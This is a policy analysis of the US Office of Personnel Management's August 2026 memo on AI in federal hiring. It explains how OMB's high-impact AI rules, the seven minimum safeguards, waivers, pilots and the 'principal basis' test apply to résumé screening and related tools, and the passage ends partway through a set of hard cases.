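# The US Office of Personnel Management's August 2026 memo on AI in federal hiring

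## What the memo is and the hiring process it covers

On August 27, 2026, the US Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the federal civil service, issued guidance to the heads of federal departments and agencies in a memorandum, *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Hiring Process* (2026). OPM's director, Scott Kupor, wrote that several common uses of AI in hiring are generally not "high-impact". The government's AI policy reserves that label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with serious effects on people, such as whether they get a job, and requires seven safeguards for such AI. An agency that follows the memo can use AI without those safeguards to draft a job announcement, summarize a résumé against a job's requirements, check a file for missing papers before a job offer, or look for patterns in completed hiring. Officials must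 still review the evidence independently wherever the AI's work bears on an applicant, and the agency must record in writing why the label does not apply.

In the memo, OPM was interpreting M-25-21, a policy that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued on April 3, 2025. OMB is the White House office that sets the rules for agencies' use of AI, while OPM has authority over personnel. The Congressional Research Service explained in *Federal Hiring Process for Positions in the Competitive Civil Service* (2025) that OPM sets standards and provides tools, while agencies do the hiring, because OPM has delegated the power to examine applicants to agency heads. The tools include USAJOBS, the website that lists vacancies, and USA Staffing, the system that stores applications. Kupor wrote that OPM would keep adding AI features to both, so OPM supplies AI for hiring as well as advising on it.

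### An ordinary federal hire, step by step

About 1.2 million people had jobs in the competitive service in September 2024, more than half of the federal workforce. Applicants for these jobs compete under rules that go back to the Civil Service Act of 1883, which replaced a system of political patronage. Agencies vary the steps, and some hire through special authorities that skip parts of the process, but hiring usually follows this order.

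**Position description.** A hire starts when a manager needs to fill a job. Since late 2025, the manager has needed approval from a strategic hiring committee, which the executive order *Ensuring Continued Accountability in Federal Hiring* required every agency to create. The manager and the human resources (HR) office then review the position description, the official account of the job's duties. The agency uses OPM's classification standards to determine the job's occupation, grade and pay.

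**Job analysis.** The manager and the HR office next identify the job's tasks and the skills they require, or confirm an analysis the agency already has. In the Congressional Research Service's example of a contract specialist at the Department of the Interior, one task is negotiating contracts and the matching skill is contracting and procurement. The manager and the HR office use the analysis to choose how to assess applicants, and they may adopt a crediting plan, the scoring guide that raters later use to grade everyone who qualifies. A mistake at this stage affects every applicant because all the later steps measure people against what the agency decides here.

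**Announcement.** HR staff and the hiring official write the vacancy announcement, and the agency posts it on USAJOBS. An OPM regulation lists 18 things the announcement must contain, including the required qualifications, the basis for rating applicants, and instructions for claiming veterans' preference (a legal advantage for eligible veterans).

**Eligibility, minimum qualifications and veterans' preference.** After the announcement closes, the agency's HR office decides whether each applicant can legally hold the job, based on criteria such as citizenship, age or, if the vacancy is open only to certain groups, membership in one of them. It rejects ineligible applicants, however strong their résumés. HR specialists then decide whether the remaining applicants meet the minimum qualifications, which are the experience or education required to be considered. OPM writes most of these standards.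 HR staff also check the documents supporting any claim to veterans' preference.

**Rating.** The HR office rates the remaining applicants using the assessment chosen earlier, then applies veterans' preference to the results. For years, many agencies used questionnaires on which applicants graded their own skills, often from 1 to 5. OPM now requires the "rule of many", a ranking method it finalized in September 2025. Under this method, the agency sets a passing score that yields enough candidates for the manager to consider.

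**Referral list.** The HR office sends the manager a list of the candidates who advance, called a certificate of eligibles. It also tells the other applicants their status. They are no longer considered in that competition.

**Selection.** The manager reads the applications, interviews any applicants they choose, checks references and picks a candidate. Agencies have wide discretion at this stage and mostly follow their own policies on how many people to interview and what to ask.

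**Final offer.** The HR office audits the list for legal compliance and makes a tentative offer. It then starts a background investigation with the security office and makes the official offer afterward.

OPM has long suggested a maximum length for each of these steps. The table follows OPM's *Hiring Elements End-to-End Hiring Roadmap*, whose figures add up to 80 days.

| Step | Who is responsible | Maximum calendar days |
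|---|---|---|
| Confirm the need and request the hire | Manager | 2 |
| Review the position description | Manager and HR office | 1 |
| Confirm the job analysis and choose the assessment | Manager and HR office | 5 |
| Write and post the announcement | HR office | 2 |
| Receive applications | HR office | 10 |
| Decide eligibility, qualifications and preference; rate applicants | HR office | 15 |
| Issue the referral list | HR office | 1 |
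| Interview and select | Manager | 15 |
| Tentative offer | HR and security offices | 3 |
| Start the background investigation | HR and security offices | 10 |
| Official offer | HR office | 2 |
| First day of work | HR office | 14 |

The AI uses that Kupor assessed affect most of the steps before the final offer. The most sensitive ones fall in the single stage where an HR office has 15 days to determine eligibility, qualifications, preference and rating for every applicant. Until the manager receives the referral list, the independent review meant to keep AI from making the decision is usually done by an HR specialist who has many applications to get through by that deadline.

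### Why OPM wrote it

President Trump signed Executive Order 14170, on reforming federal hiring, on January 20, 2025. The White House Domestic Policy Council and OPM issued the Merit Hiring Plan on May 29, 2025. The plan directs agencies to hire people in under 80 days, according to MeriTalk, a news site on government technology. The October 2025 order that created the hiring committees made the plan binding on all federal hiring.

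The same plan gives agencies more to do in those 80 days. They may no longer use applicants' self-assessments to rate and rank them without OPM's permission, and every competitive hire must include at least one technical or alternative assessment. That is a large change. The Federation of American Scientists reported in *Hiring Process Map Permitting Workforce* (2024) that 90% of open competitive announcements relied solely on a self-assessment questionnaire and an HR résumé review. According to OPM's *FY 2026-2027 Agency Priority Goals* (2026), about 20% of positions used competency-based assessments in fiscal year 2024, and the target for 2027 is 100%. Agencies therefore have to examine applicants more closely and finish sooner. Kupor presented AI as a way to do both, and opened by warning that agencies that fail to adopt it "may be compromising efficiency and quality".

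In a blog post on the memo, *Hey Siri, Hire a Federal Employee*, OPM's chief information officer, Adam Starr, wrote that OPM had asked agencies why they did not use AI more widely in hiring and had found them "overly cautious" about the high-impact standard. He said they too often assumed that it covered any use of AI in hiring.

Starr traced the caution to incentives. An HR employee who tries a new tool risks being accused of misusing AI, while the benefits of a faster process go to other people in the agency. Without a clear policy, many employees do nothing. Starr argued that this also harms the applicant who gives up and takes another job, the manager with an empty seat and the taxpayer. On this view, the remedy is written guidance that an employee can point to, and Starr described the memo as "a documented, defensible route to AI at every step of hiring".

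The argument is plausible, and it explains why OPM would issue guidance that changes no rule. But it is OPM's own account, and Starr did not name any agencies or say how many projects had stalled. The agencies also had some reason for caution. M-25-21 presumes that AI used to determine the terms of federal employment, including pre-employment screening and hiring, is high-impact until an agency documents otherwise, so an HR office that treated a résumé-screening tool as high-impact was following the default. Applying that default to every use, or reading the high-impact label as a ban, was more clearly a mistake, and Kupor reminded agencies that the label is not a ban.

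### How long hiring takes

Starr wrote that a federal hire now takes "a whopping 87 days" on average, without naming the year or the data behind the figure. OPM's priority goals, published in March 2026, set a target of 80 days for both 2026 and 2027, from a baseline of 101 days in fiscal year 2024. FEDmanager, in *Dashboard Gives Insight into Federal Government Hiring Timelines*, reported an average of 101.2 days for fiscal year 2023. If Starr's number measures the same thing, agencies had cut two weeks from the 2024 average before OPM issued the memo, and were two-thirds of the way to the target.

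The 87-day average that Starr called "whopping" looks better beside earlier figures. According to FEDweek, an OPM official told a Senate hearing that the average was 122 days in 2009 and 106 in 2017, and called the 2017 figure disappointing compared with fiscal year 2012, when agencies also averaged 87 days. None of these averages meets the 80-day goal OPM set in 2010. Comparisons between years are loose, however, because Federal News Network reported that OPM at one point changed how agencies report time-to-hire to allow for delays outside their control.

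It is hard to say why the average fell after 2024. A hiring freeze began on January 20, 2025, with exceptions for immigration enforcement, national security and public safety, and the workforce shrank. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's audit agency, found that 18 of 22 large agencies had lost more than 10% of their civilian staff, with losses ranging from about 1% at the Department of Homeland Security to over 45% at the Department of Education. Agencies that hire fewer people, for a different mix of jobs, may report a different average without hiring any faster. *Time to Hire* (2026), by GAO's Office of Inspector General, cites fiscal year 2024 figures from OPM's public dashboard that vary widely by occupation. Hiring took 94.6 days for information technology staff but was already under 80 days for contracting staff (72.1) and HR staff (75.5).

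The breakdown of hiring time is more useful than the total for judging what AI could do. The Federation of American Scientists split the 101-day average into 55 days from the request to hire until the candidate accepted an offer, and 46 days from then until the first day of work. OPM's roadmap allows 54 days and 26 days for these stages, assuming that the offer is the tentative one, which is where OPM's *Time-to-Hire data* collection divides the process. On that assumption, agencies averaged one day more than the roadmap allows before the offer was accepted and 20 days more afterwards, when the roadmap schedules background investigations, the official offer and the wait to start.

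Of the uses Kupor listed, only the check of the file before the final offer takes place in that second stretch. AI could still lower the average by cutting the first stretch well below 54 days, and analysis of past hires might show where the later delays arise. But faster résumé screening would not have shortened the part of the process that was running late. The split between the two stretches is from 2024 and may have changed as the average fell.

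### Legal standing

The memo is OPM's interpretation of M-25-21, an OMB policy. It does not modify that policy or add stricter requirements, and M-25-21 controls if the two conflict. OPM consulted OMB in assessing particular uses, but the assessments are "not official OMB determinations", so agencies can cite them only as OPM's view.

The memo also creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. For example, a rejected applicant could not sue under the memo after learning that an official approved an AI summary without opening the résumé. The personnel, disability and privacy laws that govern federal hiring still apply.

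Each agency is responsible for determining whether its own uses of AI are high-impact. When OPM calls a use "generally not high-impact," it is describing a typical case, and the agency must still examine its own workflow. An appropriate official must then document the agency's finding to its Chief AI Officer. OPM supplied model wording for this, but agencies do not have to use it.

This arrangement only partly solves the problem that Starr described. An HR employee who wants to try a screening tool can now cite OPM's published reasoning, which should make the attempt less risky. But someone in the agency must still state in writing that officials review the record themselves, and will be accountable if those officials do not. OPM may be among those who check, since Kupor wrote that its oversight of how agencies use their delegated power to examine applicants will include AI-assisted steps.

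## What makes an AI use high-impact, and what the label requires

Whether an agency must apply the seven safeguards to a hiring tool depends first on a one-sentence definition. It comes from OMB's director, Russell Vought (2025), in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, the memo known as M-25-21, and it has two parts. The AI's output must serve as "a principal basis" for a decision or action, and that decision or action must have a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect" on at least one of these interests:

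- civil rights, civil liberties or privacy
- access to opportunities such as jobs, schooling, housing, credit and insurance
- access to critical government services or resources
- people's health and safety
- critical infrastructure or public safety
- strategic assets, such as valuable property and classified information

In hiring, the second part is rarely in doubt, because rejecting an applicant for lacking the minimum qualifications plainly has a significant effect on access to employment. Most of the argument is therefore about the first part, "principal basis", which Vought did not define any further.

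The high-impact label applies to a use of AI, not to a product. Vought applied the rules only to the functions of a system that rely on AI, so a résumé-summary feature in USA Staffing could be high-impact while the rest of the system stayed outside the policy. The same language model could be high-impact in one office and not in another. OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a response to public comments on the previous policy, gives the example of a summarization tool, which an agency would have to test quite differently if it summarized veterans' benefit applications rather than news articles.

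Software that only follows rules written by people does not count as AI under M-25-21. So the policy does not cover an automatic filter that rejects everyone who answers "no" to a citizenship question, even though the filter can end an application, as a language model can.

### How the presumption works

Vought listed 15 categories of use that OMB presumes to be high-impact, from traffic control to crime forecasting. Category (n), on federal employment, covers pre-employment screening, hiring, pay, promotion, performance management, termination and reasonable accommodation. Kupor pointed out in a footnote to the OPM memo that not every use of AI in hiring falls within this category. A use outside all 15 categories is still high-impact if it meets the definition.

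This combination of a definition and a list goes back to the 2024 policy. Some commenters had wanted an exhaustive list of consequential decisions instead. OMB refused, saying that it could not foresee every use across the government and that risk depends heavily on context. The list is therefore a starting point, and whether a use is high-impact depends on the definition.

An agency that thinks a listed use does not meet the definition must explain why in writing. An appropriate official considers what the AI produces and what could go wrong, then documents the finding, called a determination, and sends the documentation to the Chief AI Officer. Vought's text does not require the official to get approval or wait for a reply. But the Chief AI Officer may revisit a determination at any time and conclude that the use is high-impact, in which case the seven practices apply. The Chief AI Officer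 must also give OMB any determination it requests. The agency must publish a summary of each determination with its justification, or state publicly that it has none.

Vought did not say how strong the evidence for a determination must be, but Kupor advised that an agency can overcome the presumption only with "a documented factual basis" showing that the use does not meet the definition. Asserting that a person makes the final decision isn't enough, because Vought wrote that a use can be high-impact with or without human oversight.

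Agencies can set stricter procedures for themselves, and OPM did so in *AI Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21*, by its acting Chief AI Officer, Perryn Ashmore (2025). Under the plan, a program office completes an impact assessment for each system and the agency's AI Governance Board makes the formal determination. The plan's list of factors repeats the six interests from the definition but omits the principal-basis test. The omission may be loose drafting, but an OPM employee who followed the list literally would have treated any AI affecting access to employment as high-impact, whatever part it played in the decision. Starr later called a similar view in other agencies "overly cautious."

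Agencies must still publish summaries of their determinations and waivers, but they have little guidance on what a summary of a determination should contain. Vought promised detailed instructions for the public summaries. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) provides them for waivers, with a deadline of April 3, 2026, but not for determinations. OMB's *2024 Guidance for AI Use Case Inventories* (2024) had covered both. M-25-21 is also inconsistent about what agencies must send to OMB. Under the main text, agencies provide determinations on request. Under a table at the end, they report determinations directly every year, but the paragraph the table cites concerns only waivers.

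The public AI use case inventories only partly fill this gap. OMB requires agencies to answer nine questions about risk management, such as whether they tested the AI before deployment, but only for fully deployed uses that they have found to be high-impact. If an agency determines that a use is not high-impact, it therefore doesn't have to report those answers or apply the safeguards. OMB also allows agencies to report certain common uses collectively instead of individually, including AI that writes first drafts of documents, which might well cover a draft job announcement.

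### A puzzle in the list of presumed uses

Vought attached an odd condition to the 15 categories. AI in those categories is presumed high-impact only if it "serves as a principal basis for an agency decision or action", but whether it does is half of what the agency is supposed to determine.

If agencies take the sentence literally, an HR office would first decide for itself whether a tool's output is a principal basis for the decision. If it decided that the output was not, no presumption would arise, nobody would have to write to the Chief AI Officer, and there would be no determination to publish, so contested cases would leave no record. If it decided that the output was, the only thing left to presume would be a significant effect on someone's access to a job. That effect is usually obvious, so the presumption would add almost nothing in hiring.

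The list can also be read by subject, in which case any AI used for pre-employment screening would be presumed high-impact. The agency would have to explain in writing why the label does not apply, even if its reason is that the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision.

The rest of M-25-21 supports the second reading. Vought wrote that uses in these categories are "automatically presumed" to be high-impact, and required documentation whenever an official finds that one does not meet the definition. Under footnote 27, AI can be part of a process in a high-impact category and still fall outside the definition, because its output is not actually a principal basis. That footnote would make little sense if the categories included only AI whose output is a principal basis.

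Kupor applied the list by subject too, at least for the most sensitive uses. The OPM memo treats résumé screening and candidate scoring as presumed high-impact before considering whether the output is a principal basis for a decision. Kupor was less definite about drafting job announcements and checking files before an offer, which "may fall under" the presumption, but he told agencies to document their determinations to the Chief AI Officer in any case. An agency could still argue for the literal reading, but that would contradict the guidance it was relying on.

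### The seven minimum practices

An agency must follow seven minimum practices for any high-impact use. The example below is a tool that checks each application for a contract specialist job and shows an HR specialist whether the applicant appears to meet the minimum qualifications. OMB stated the practices in general terms, so some of what follows is a reasonable application of them to this tool rather than OMB's wording.

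1. Pre-deployment testing. The agency must test the tool under conditions that reflect its expected use, and plan for the risks. It could run the tool on old applications that HR specialists have already judged and count how many qualified people the tool marks as unqualified. If the vendor will not share the model or its data, the agency must test from the outside, for example by submitting sample résumés. Vought set no minimum accuracy, so the agency decides how many errors are too many.

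2. An AI impact assessment. Before deployment, the agency must write down the tool's purpose, its expected benefit compared with the existing process, the quality of its data, its possible effects on privacy and civil rights, its costs, and a schedule for reassessing it. For a résumé tool, the agency would have to note any information in the data about legally protected classes, and describe how it plans to reduce the risk of unlawful discrimination. Someone in the agency who took no part in developing the tool must then review the assessment and identify concerns or gaps. M-25-21 gives this independent reviewer no power to block the tool. But the reviewer's comments go into the file and to the official who signs to accept the risk, so that official cannot easily claim later to have been unaware of a problem.

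3. Ongoing monitoring. A résumé tool can change without the agency touching it, for instance when the vendor updates the underlying model. The agency must keep testing the tool and have people review it periodically, where feasible, to catch such changes and any harm to performance, security, privacy or civil rights. Repeating the original test after each update would be one way to do this. So would checking the tool again before the office uses it for a different occupation.

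4. Training. The HR specialists who use the tool need periodic training in how to interpret its output and manage its risks. The training should be specific to the tool and to the way the office uses it, so a general course on AI would not be enough.

5. Human oversight. The agency must provide oversight, intervention and accountability suited to the use, and a fail-safe against significant harm when practicable. For this tool, a fail-safe might be a setting that stops the system from sending a rejection until an HR specialist has opened the application.

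6. Remedies or appeals. Applicants affected by an AI-enabled decision must have access to a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. The agency can extend a process it already has. But Vought did not require agencies to tell applicants that AI played a part, so a rejected contract specialist might not know that there was anything about the tool to challenge.

7. Feedback. HR specialists and the public must have a way to comment on the tool, where appropriate, and the agency must use the comments in its decisions about it. Vought's suggestions include watching people use the system, sending short surveys and holding public hearings.

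The qualifiers weaken some of these duties, because an agency could decide that monitoring is not feasible or that an appeal is not appropriate. Testing and the impact assessment have no such exceptions, and they involve most of the work before a tool goes live. Vought told agencies to keep all these measures proportionate to the risk, so a small tool used by one office need not get the same treatment as one that screens applicants across the government.

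Agencies had 365 days to document that they followed the practices for every high-impact use. Brookings' *New OMB memos signal continuity in federal AI policy* gives the deadline as April 15, 2026, but OMB's reporting guidance uses April 3, which is 365 days after the memo's date. If a high-impact use does not comply, the agency must safely stop using the AI function. Under the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) *Compliance Plan for OMB Memorandum M-25-21* (2025), divisions that missed the deadline would stop using the tool until they complied. The deadline had passed by the time OPM urged agencies to adopt more AI in hiring, so an agency must finish the testing and the assessment for any new high-impact screening tool before deploying it.

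Like Kupor, Quinn Anex-Ries, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Center for Democracy & Technology, does not read the label as a ban. In an interview with Alder (2026) for *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring*, Anex-Ries described the required practices as commonsense safeguards. That seems right, because an agency could still screen résumés with AI that works, but it would have to find out whether the AI works and have someone sign off on the finding.

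### Waivers and pilots

An agency's Chief AI Officer may also waive one or more of the practices for a particular AI application that the agency accepts is high-impact, after a written risk assessment specific to that system and its context. A waiver is allowed only if following the practice would increase risks to safety or rights overall, or would create "an unacceptable impediment ...". An HR office that merely found an impact assessment slow would have trouble meeting either condition.

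The Chief AI Officer cannot delegate the power to grant waivers to a subordinate, must certify each year that each waiver is still valid, and must reassess it if conditions change significantly. The agency must report to OMB within 30 days of granting or revoking a waiver, and must also release a public summary. Even when an agency withholds a use from its public inventory, OMB requires it to publish how many uses have a waiver and how many practices it has waived for each.

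When OMB consulted the public on its 2024 policy, commenters worried that Chief AI Officers would have too much discretion over waivers, and some wanted OMB to impose time limits or abolish waivers. In response, OMB kept waivers but added the annual certification and the public summaries, and Vought retained both.

The dispute has since come up again at the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What's new in Homeland Security's updated AI policy*. A DHS directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the department's Chief AI Officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions on certain uses. Tom Bowman, also of the Center for Democracy & Technology, told Wilkinson that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule", and objected that the waiver clause requires no independent review, public notice or expiry date. But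 DHS waivers must be consistent with government-wide policy, so the department would presumably still have to meet the conditions in M-25-21 to skip a minimum practice for a high-impact hiring tool.

Pilots are the other exception. An agency can test a high-impact use without the minimum practices if the program is limited in scale and duration and the Chief AI Officer certifies and centrally tracks it, though the agency must still apply the practices where practicable. When possible, people who may interact with the AI must be able to opt in or out, with enough notice to make an informed choice. In a hiring pilot, this seems to mean telling applicants about the tool before they apply and offering them a human reviewer instead. Vought did not say how small or short a pilot must be, and "when possible" could let an agency skip the opt-out.

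Kupor told agencies to keep determinations and waiver requests in separate documents because they serve different purposes. The differences are substantial:

| | Determination | Waiver | Pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basis | The use does not meet the high-impact definition | A practice would increase overall risk or impede critical operations | The agency is trying out the use on a limited scale |
| Who decides | An appropriate official, who notifies the Chief AI Officer | The Chief AI Officer | The Chief AI Officer |
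| Practices the agency may skip | All seven | Only those the waiver names | Any that are not practicable |
| Yearly certification | No | Yes | No, but the pilot must be of limited duration |
| Report to OMB | On request, under the main text | Within 30 days | None specified |
| Public summary | Yes | Yes | None specified |

A determination is the easiest of the three for an HR office because it lifts all seven practices at once, needs no yearly certification, and does not require a finding that the safeguards themselves would do harm. But it is available only if the facts support it, and a waiver is the appropriate option for an agency whose officials rely on the AI's output. OPM's waiver template has a space for listing the controls that would remain, such as audit logs or checks on a sample of the results.

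### How the 2024 policy differed

The phrase "principal basis" is older than M-25-21. Shalanda Young, OMB director under President Biden, used it in her 2024 memo *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (M-24-10) to define "rights-impacting" AI. The term covered AI whose output served as a principal basis for a decision with a legal, material, binding or similarly significant effect on a person's rights or opportunities, including equitable access to employment. Young had a separate category for AI that affected safety. Vought merged the two into the single high-impact category. According to the White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025), it covers uses that need "heightened due diligence". Anex-Ries, quoted in IAPP's *OMB memos outline government's new AI use, procurement standards*, thought agencies would find this easier because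 they have only one determination to make.

The more important change for hiring was in the presumption. In M-24-10, Young presumed that AI affected rights if an agency used it "to control or significantly influence the outcomes" of listed decisions, including pre-employment screening and hiring. That is a lower bar than being a principal basis for a decision. An AI summary that shapes how an HR specialist reads a résumé might significantly influence the result without being a principal basis for it. A summary that did so fell within the presumption, and the agency had to justify excluding it.

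Vought replaced "control or significantly influence" with "serves as a principal basis", so the presumption now repeats part of the definition. He may have been trying to narrow the list, but the repetition could also be an oversight. The same passage refers agencies to the definition "in Section 6", although it is in section 5. The definitions were in section 6 of M-24-10, so OMB seems to have adapted the older text and missed a cross-reference.

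Anex-Ries's main criticism of current practice concerns the gap between the two phrases. He told Alder that a tool can have "a really significant impact on an outcome" and an agency may still not consider it high-impact. M-24-10 would not necessarily have led to a different result, because Young also directed agencies to consider whether the output was a principal basis for a decision. A résumé-summary tool could therefore have fallen outside the safeguards in 2024 as well.

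This determination would have been harder to make under M-24-10. The Chief AI Officer had to make it personally, based on a documented risk assessment specific to the system and its context. The agency then had to report it to OMB within 30 days and certify every year that it was still valid. Vought kept both requirements for waivers but dropped them for determinations. An appropriate official can now make a determination by writing to the Chief AI Officer.

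Applicants also lost some safeguards that had applied to tools with the label. For rights-impacting AI, Young's memo, M-24-10, required agencies to test for significant differences in performance between demographic groups, notify people when AI led to an adverse decision about them, and let people opt out in favor of a human alternative where practicable. None of these is among the seven practices in M-25-21, although the impact assessment and monitoring still have to address civil rights. M-24-10 also had no general exemption for pilots. It encouraged limited releases as a final stage of testing, with strong monitoring and safeguards in place.

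OMB does not appear to have amended or replaced M-25-21 since OPM issued its memo in August 2026. On October 21, Wilkinson still described it as OMB's guidance on federal AI use. OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) sets further rules for agencies buying language models. It gave them until March 11, 2026 to update their procurement policies so that contracts for such models require compliance with OMB's "Unbiased AI Principles" and employees have a way to report outputs that violate them. The 2025 memo expires two years after it was issued unless OMB's director decides otherwise.

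## When AI output is a principal basis for a decision

OMB never defined "principal basis", so OPM had to interpret the phrase before telling agencies which hiring tools it covers. OPM takes the basis of a decision to be whatever justifies it. An official who has reviewed the evidence properly can justify the decision without the AI, so the AI's output is generally not a principal basis, even though the official used it. Almost every assessment in the OPM memo depends on this argument.

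### OPM's argument

Kupor did not number the steps, but the argument runs like this:

1. AI is high-impact only if its output serves as a principal basis for a decision or action that seriously affects someone, for instance by denying them a job.
2. The basis of a decision is whatever supplies its justification.
3. An official who independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and adopts the result supplies that justification.
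4. So when an official does this, the AI's output is generally not a principal basis, and the use is generally not high-impact.

The first premise restates M-25-21. The next two are OPM's interpretation, and Kupor presented them as "OPM's view".

The argument has considerable merit. Starr gave the example of a minimum-qualifications review, in which the job's requirements and the résumé determine the outcome. If AI highlights the relevant lines, the HR specialist finds them sooner, but the applicant still qualifies because of the experience those lines describe. Before AI, a junior colleague might have marked up the same résumé, and nobody would have called those marks the basis of the decision.

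Footnote 27 of M-25-21 also supports this. In it, Vought allowed for some AI to help with decisions such as hiring without triggering the seven safeguards. If any influence on the result were enough to trigger them, the footnote would apply to almost nothing.

Kupor also accepted that a person's sign-off is not enough. He wrote that the inquiry is "functional, not formal", so an agency has to find out what actually justifies the decision. If officials ratify the AI's output without looking at the underlying record, the output is a principal basis, whatever the written procedure requires.

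MeriTalk reported this limit accurately. Government Executive's *OPM memo pushes agencies to speed up hiring with AI* (2026) was less precise, saying that the label typically does not apply to tools if a person independently reviews the candidate's record "or other safeguards are in place". Safeguards such as audit logs and spot checks are useful, but on OPM's reasoning they cannot replace the review because they do not justify rejecting any particular applicant.

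### Justification and cause

The premise most open to dispute is that a decision's basis is its justification, the reasons that support it. The basis could also be its cause, which is whatever led the official to make the decision. The two are usually the same, but AI can make them differ.

Suppose a contract specialist job requires a year of experience negotiating contracts, and an AI summary describes one applicant's background as mainly clerical. The HR specialist reads the résumé expecting a clerk, takes a line about "handling supplier agreements" to mean filing, and rejects the applicant. The specialist's written reason cites the résumé correctly and would satisfy most auditors, even though the summary led to the rejection. Without the summary, the specialist might have taken the same line to mean negotiating.

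M-25-21 does not say whether a "principal basis" is what causes a decision or what justifies it. OPM has decent reasons for choosing justification. People often use "basis" for the stated grounds of an official decision. A purely causal test would also cover too much, since a search box or the order of files in a folder can affect who gets a job. And an auditor can check from the file whether the stated reasons hold up, but not what actually influenced the specialist who wrote them.

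On the other hand, the safeguards exist to prevent harm, and a well-documented file doesn't help an applicant who lost a job because of a misleading summary. A test of justification is also easier to satisfy on paper. Kupor told agencies to identify what actually justifies a decision, but to look for it in "the documented workflow". Officials often write their reasons after deciding, and one who has accepted the AI's conclusion can usually find something in the résumé to support it.

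Kupor partly closed this gap with a further condition. For tools that assess applicants, the agency must ensure that the official "would reach the same result on review of the source documents". It therefore matters again whether the AI output caused the decision. If the specialist would have passed the hypothetical clerk without the summary, the rejection fails the condition, even if the written reason is sound.

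The condition's meaning is unclear, however. On a strict reading, it requires that the same specialist would have made the same decision without the AI. AI could then speed up the specialist's work but never change a result, which is hard to reconcile with Starr's claim that adding AI to human judgment "leads to better outcomes". If the AI finds a qualifying line that the specialist would have missed, the applicant passes because of the AI, so the use fails the condition even though the AI helped. On a loose reading, the specialist only has to check the résumé and find that it supports the result. That would allow useful discoveries like this one, but it would also allow the rejection of the supposed clerk.

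A reading between these fits OPM's aims better. Under it, AI output is not a principal basis for a decision if a careful reviewer who had only the source documents would reach the same result. An agency could test this by having one specialist decide a sample of cases with the AI and another decide the same cases without it. The agency would then look at the disagreements, especially over applicants whom only the first specialist rejected. Two people will sometimes disagree without any AI, so the agency would also need to know how often that happens. This process includes much of the pre-deployment testing that M-25-21 requires for high-impact AI, so an agency that wanted solid evidence for its determination would have to do some of the work that the determination excuses.

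The word "independently" must allow the official to see the AI's output, because Kupor expected the official to review the whole package, including the AI summary. To evaluate the "decisional logic", an HR specialist can only check the argument that leads from the evidence to the result, for example that two earlier jobs add up to a year of negotiating contracts, since the specialist has no way to follow the computation inside a language model. That is a reasonable thing to ask, but it takes time, and the more of the file the specialist has to read, the less time the AI saves.

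### "A" principal basis, not "the" principal basis

M-25-21 covers AI whose output is "a" principal basis for a decision, so a decision can have more than one. Even if an official's judgment is one principal basis, the AI's output may be another. OPM's conclusion follows only if a proper review rules out a second principal basis. Kupor's wording suggests he assumed this, since he asked what supplies "the justification", as though it had a single source.

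An applicant for the contract specialist job might have held five part-time posts with overlapping dates. The AI adds up the relevant experience and reports 11 months, one month short of the requirement. The HR specialist reads the whole résumé and agrees about which posts are relevant, but takes the total from the AI. The rejection depends as much on the AI's arithmetic as on the specialist's judgment of relevance, so both are a principal basis for it. The specialist would have to redo the sum to keep the tool outside the definition.

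The word "principal" limits this reasoning. If AI only corrects the spelling in the specialist's notes, it contributes to the file without being a principal basis for the decision. Kupor's own conditions make it harder for OPM to argue that a summary is usually minor too, as one document among many in the package. He expected officials to rely on the package, "including (but not limited to) the summary", and he told agencies to check the accuracy of résumé tools well enough "to support the official's reliance". So OPM accepts some reliance on the AI, but the memo does not settle how much would be too much.

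The arithmetic example suggests a workable rule. AI output was a principal basis for a decision if the decision depended on a fact the AI supplied and nobody checked that fact against the source. This is consistent with Kupor's insistence that officials trace their reasons to identifiable evidence in the application. An HR office could also explain this rule to its staff in one sentence, which it couldn't do with the distinction between justification and cause.

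### AI that "merely informs" a decision

Section 7 of M-25-21, on understanding risk, seems at first to contradict the OPM memo. Vought counted risks from using AI "to inform, influence, decide, or execute" a decision, including when the AI "merely informs" the decision, when a person oversees the AI, and when the people involved do not know how far it influenced them. The factors he listed as making these risks worse include using AI where people reasonably expect a human to be primarily responsible, as many job applicants presumably do. In the OPM memo, however, Kupor wrote that an output that "merely informs" a decision is not a principal basis for it, provided that the record independently justifies the decision.

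OPM's best reply is that section 7 describes what can go wrong with AI, while the definition determines when the seven practices are mandatory. AI can create risks without being high-impact. If every use that informed a decision were high-impact, the words "principal basis" would be redundant. This reply seems right, and section 7 does not widen the definition.

Still, section 7 is relevant to how agencies apply the definition. In the sentence that carries footnote 27, Vought wrote that agencies should evaluate the AI's output "and its potential risks" when they assess whether the definition applies. An agency therefore has to consider risk as well as what justifies its decisions, and OMB explained in section 7 what it means by risk. Kupor repeated this advice more softly in each of his assessments, writing that agencies are "encouraged" to follow M-25-21 on the point.

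The list of presumed high-impact uses is also evidence that OMB thought advice could be a principal basis, because it includes uses where a person would normally see the AI's output and then decide. The category on federal employment includes "recommending disciplinary action". The law enforcement category includes producing risk assessments about individuals, and another covers translation for an interaction that "directly informs an agency decision or action".

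An agency can rebut the presumption, so the list does not refute OPM's argument. But under the list, a tool does not fall outside the definition simply because it recommends and someone else decides. On OPM's account, that depends on how the other person uses the recommendation.

### Four hard cases

The contract specialist job, with its requirement of a year spent negotiating contracts, is useful for testing where the argument holds.

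Suppose an AI summary of a résumé omits the decisive line. The applicant worked for three years as an office manager, and a line on the fourth page mentions negotiating supply contracts for 18 months. The AI cites the job titles correctly but reports no contracting experience. A specialist who checks only the citations will find them accurate, because they lead only to what the AI found. The use is then high-impact on OPM's terms, because the specialist did not review "the entirety of the package".

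If the specialist reads all four pages and still misses the line, the answer is less clear. People also overlook lines in résumés without AI, and one mistake does not make a tool high-impact. The agency would need to know whether specialists miss more such lines with the summary than without it. Starr's example has the same limit, because highlighting helps with the lines the AI marks but may draw attention away from the others.

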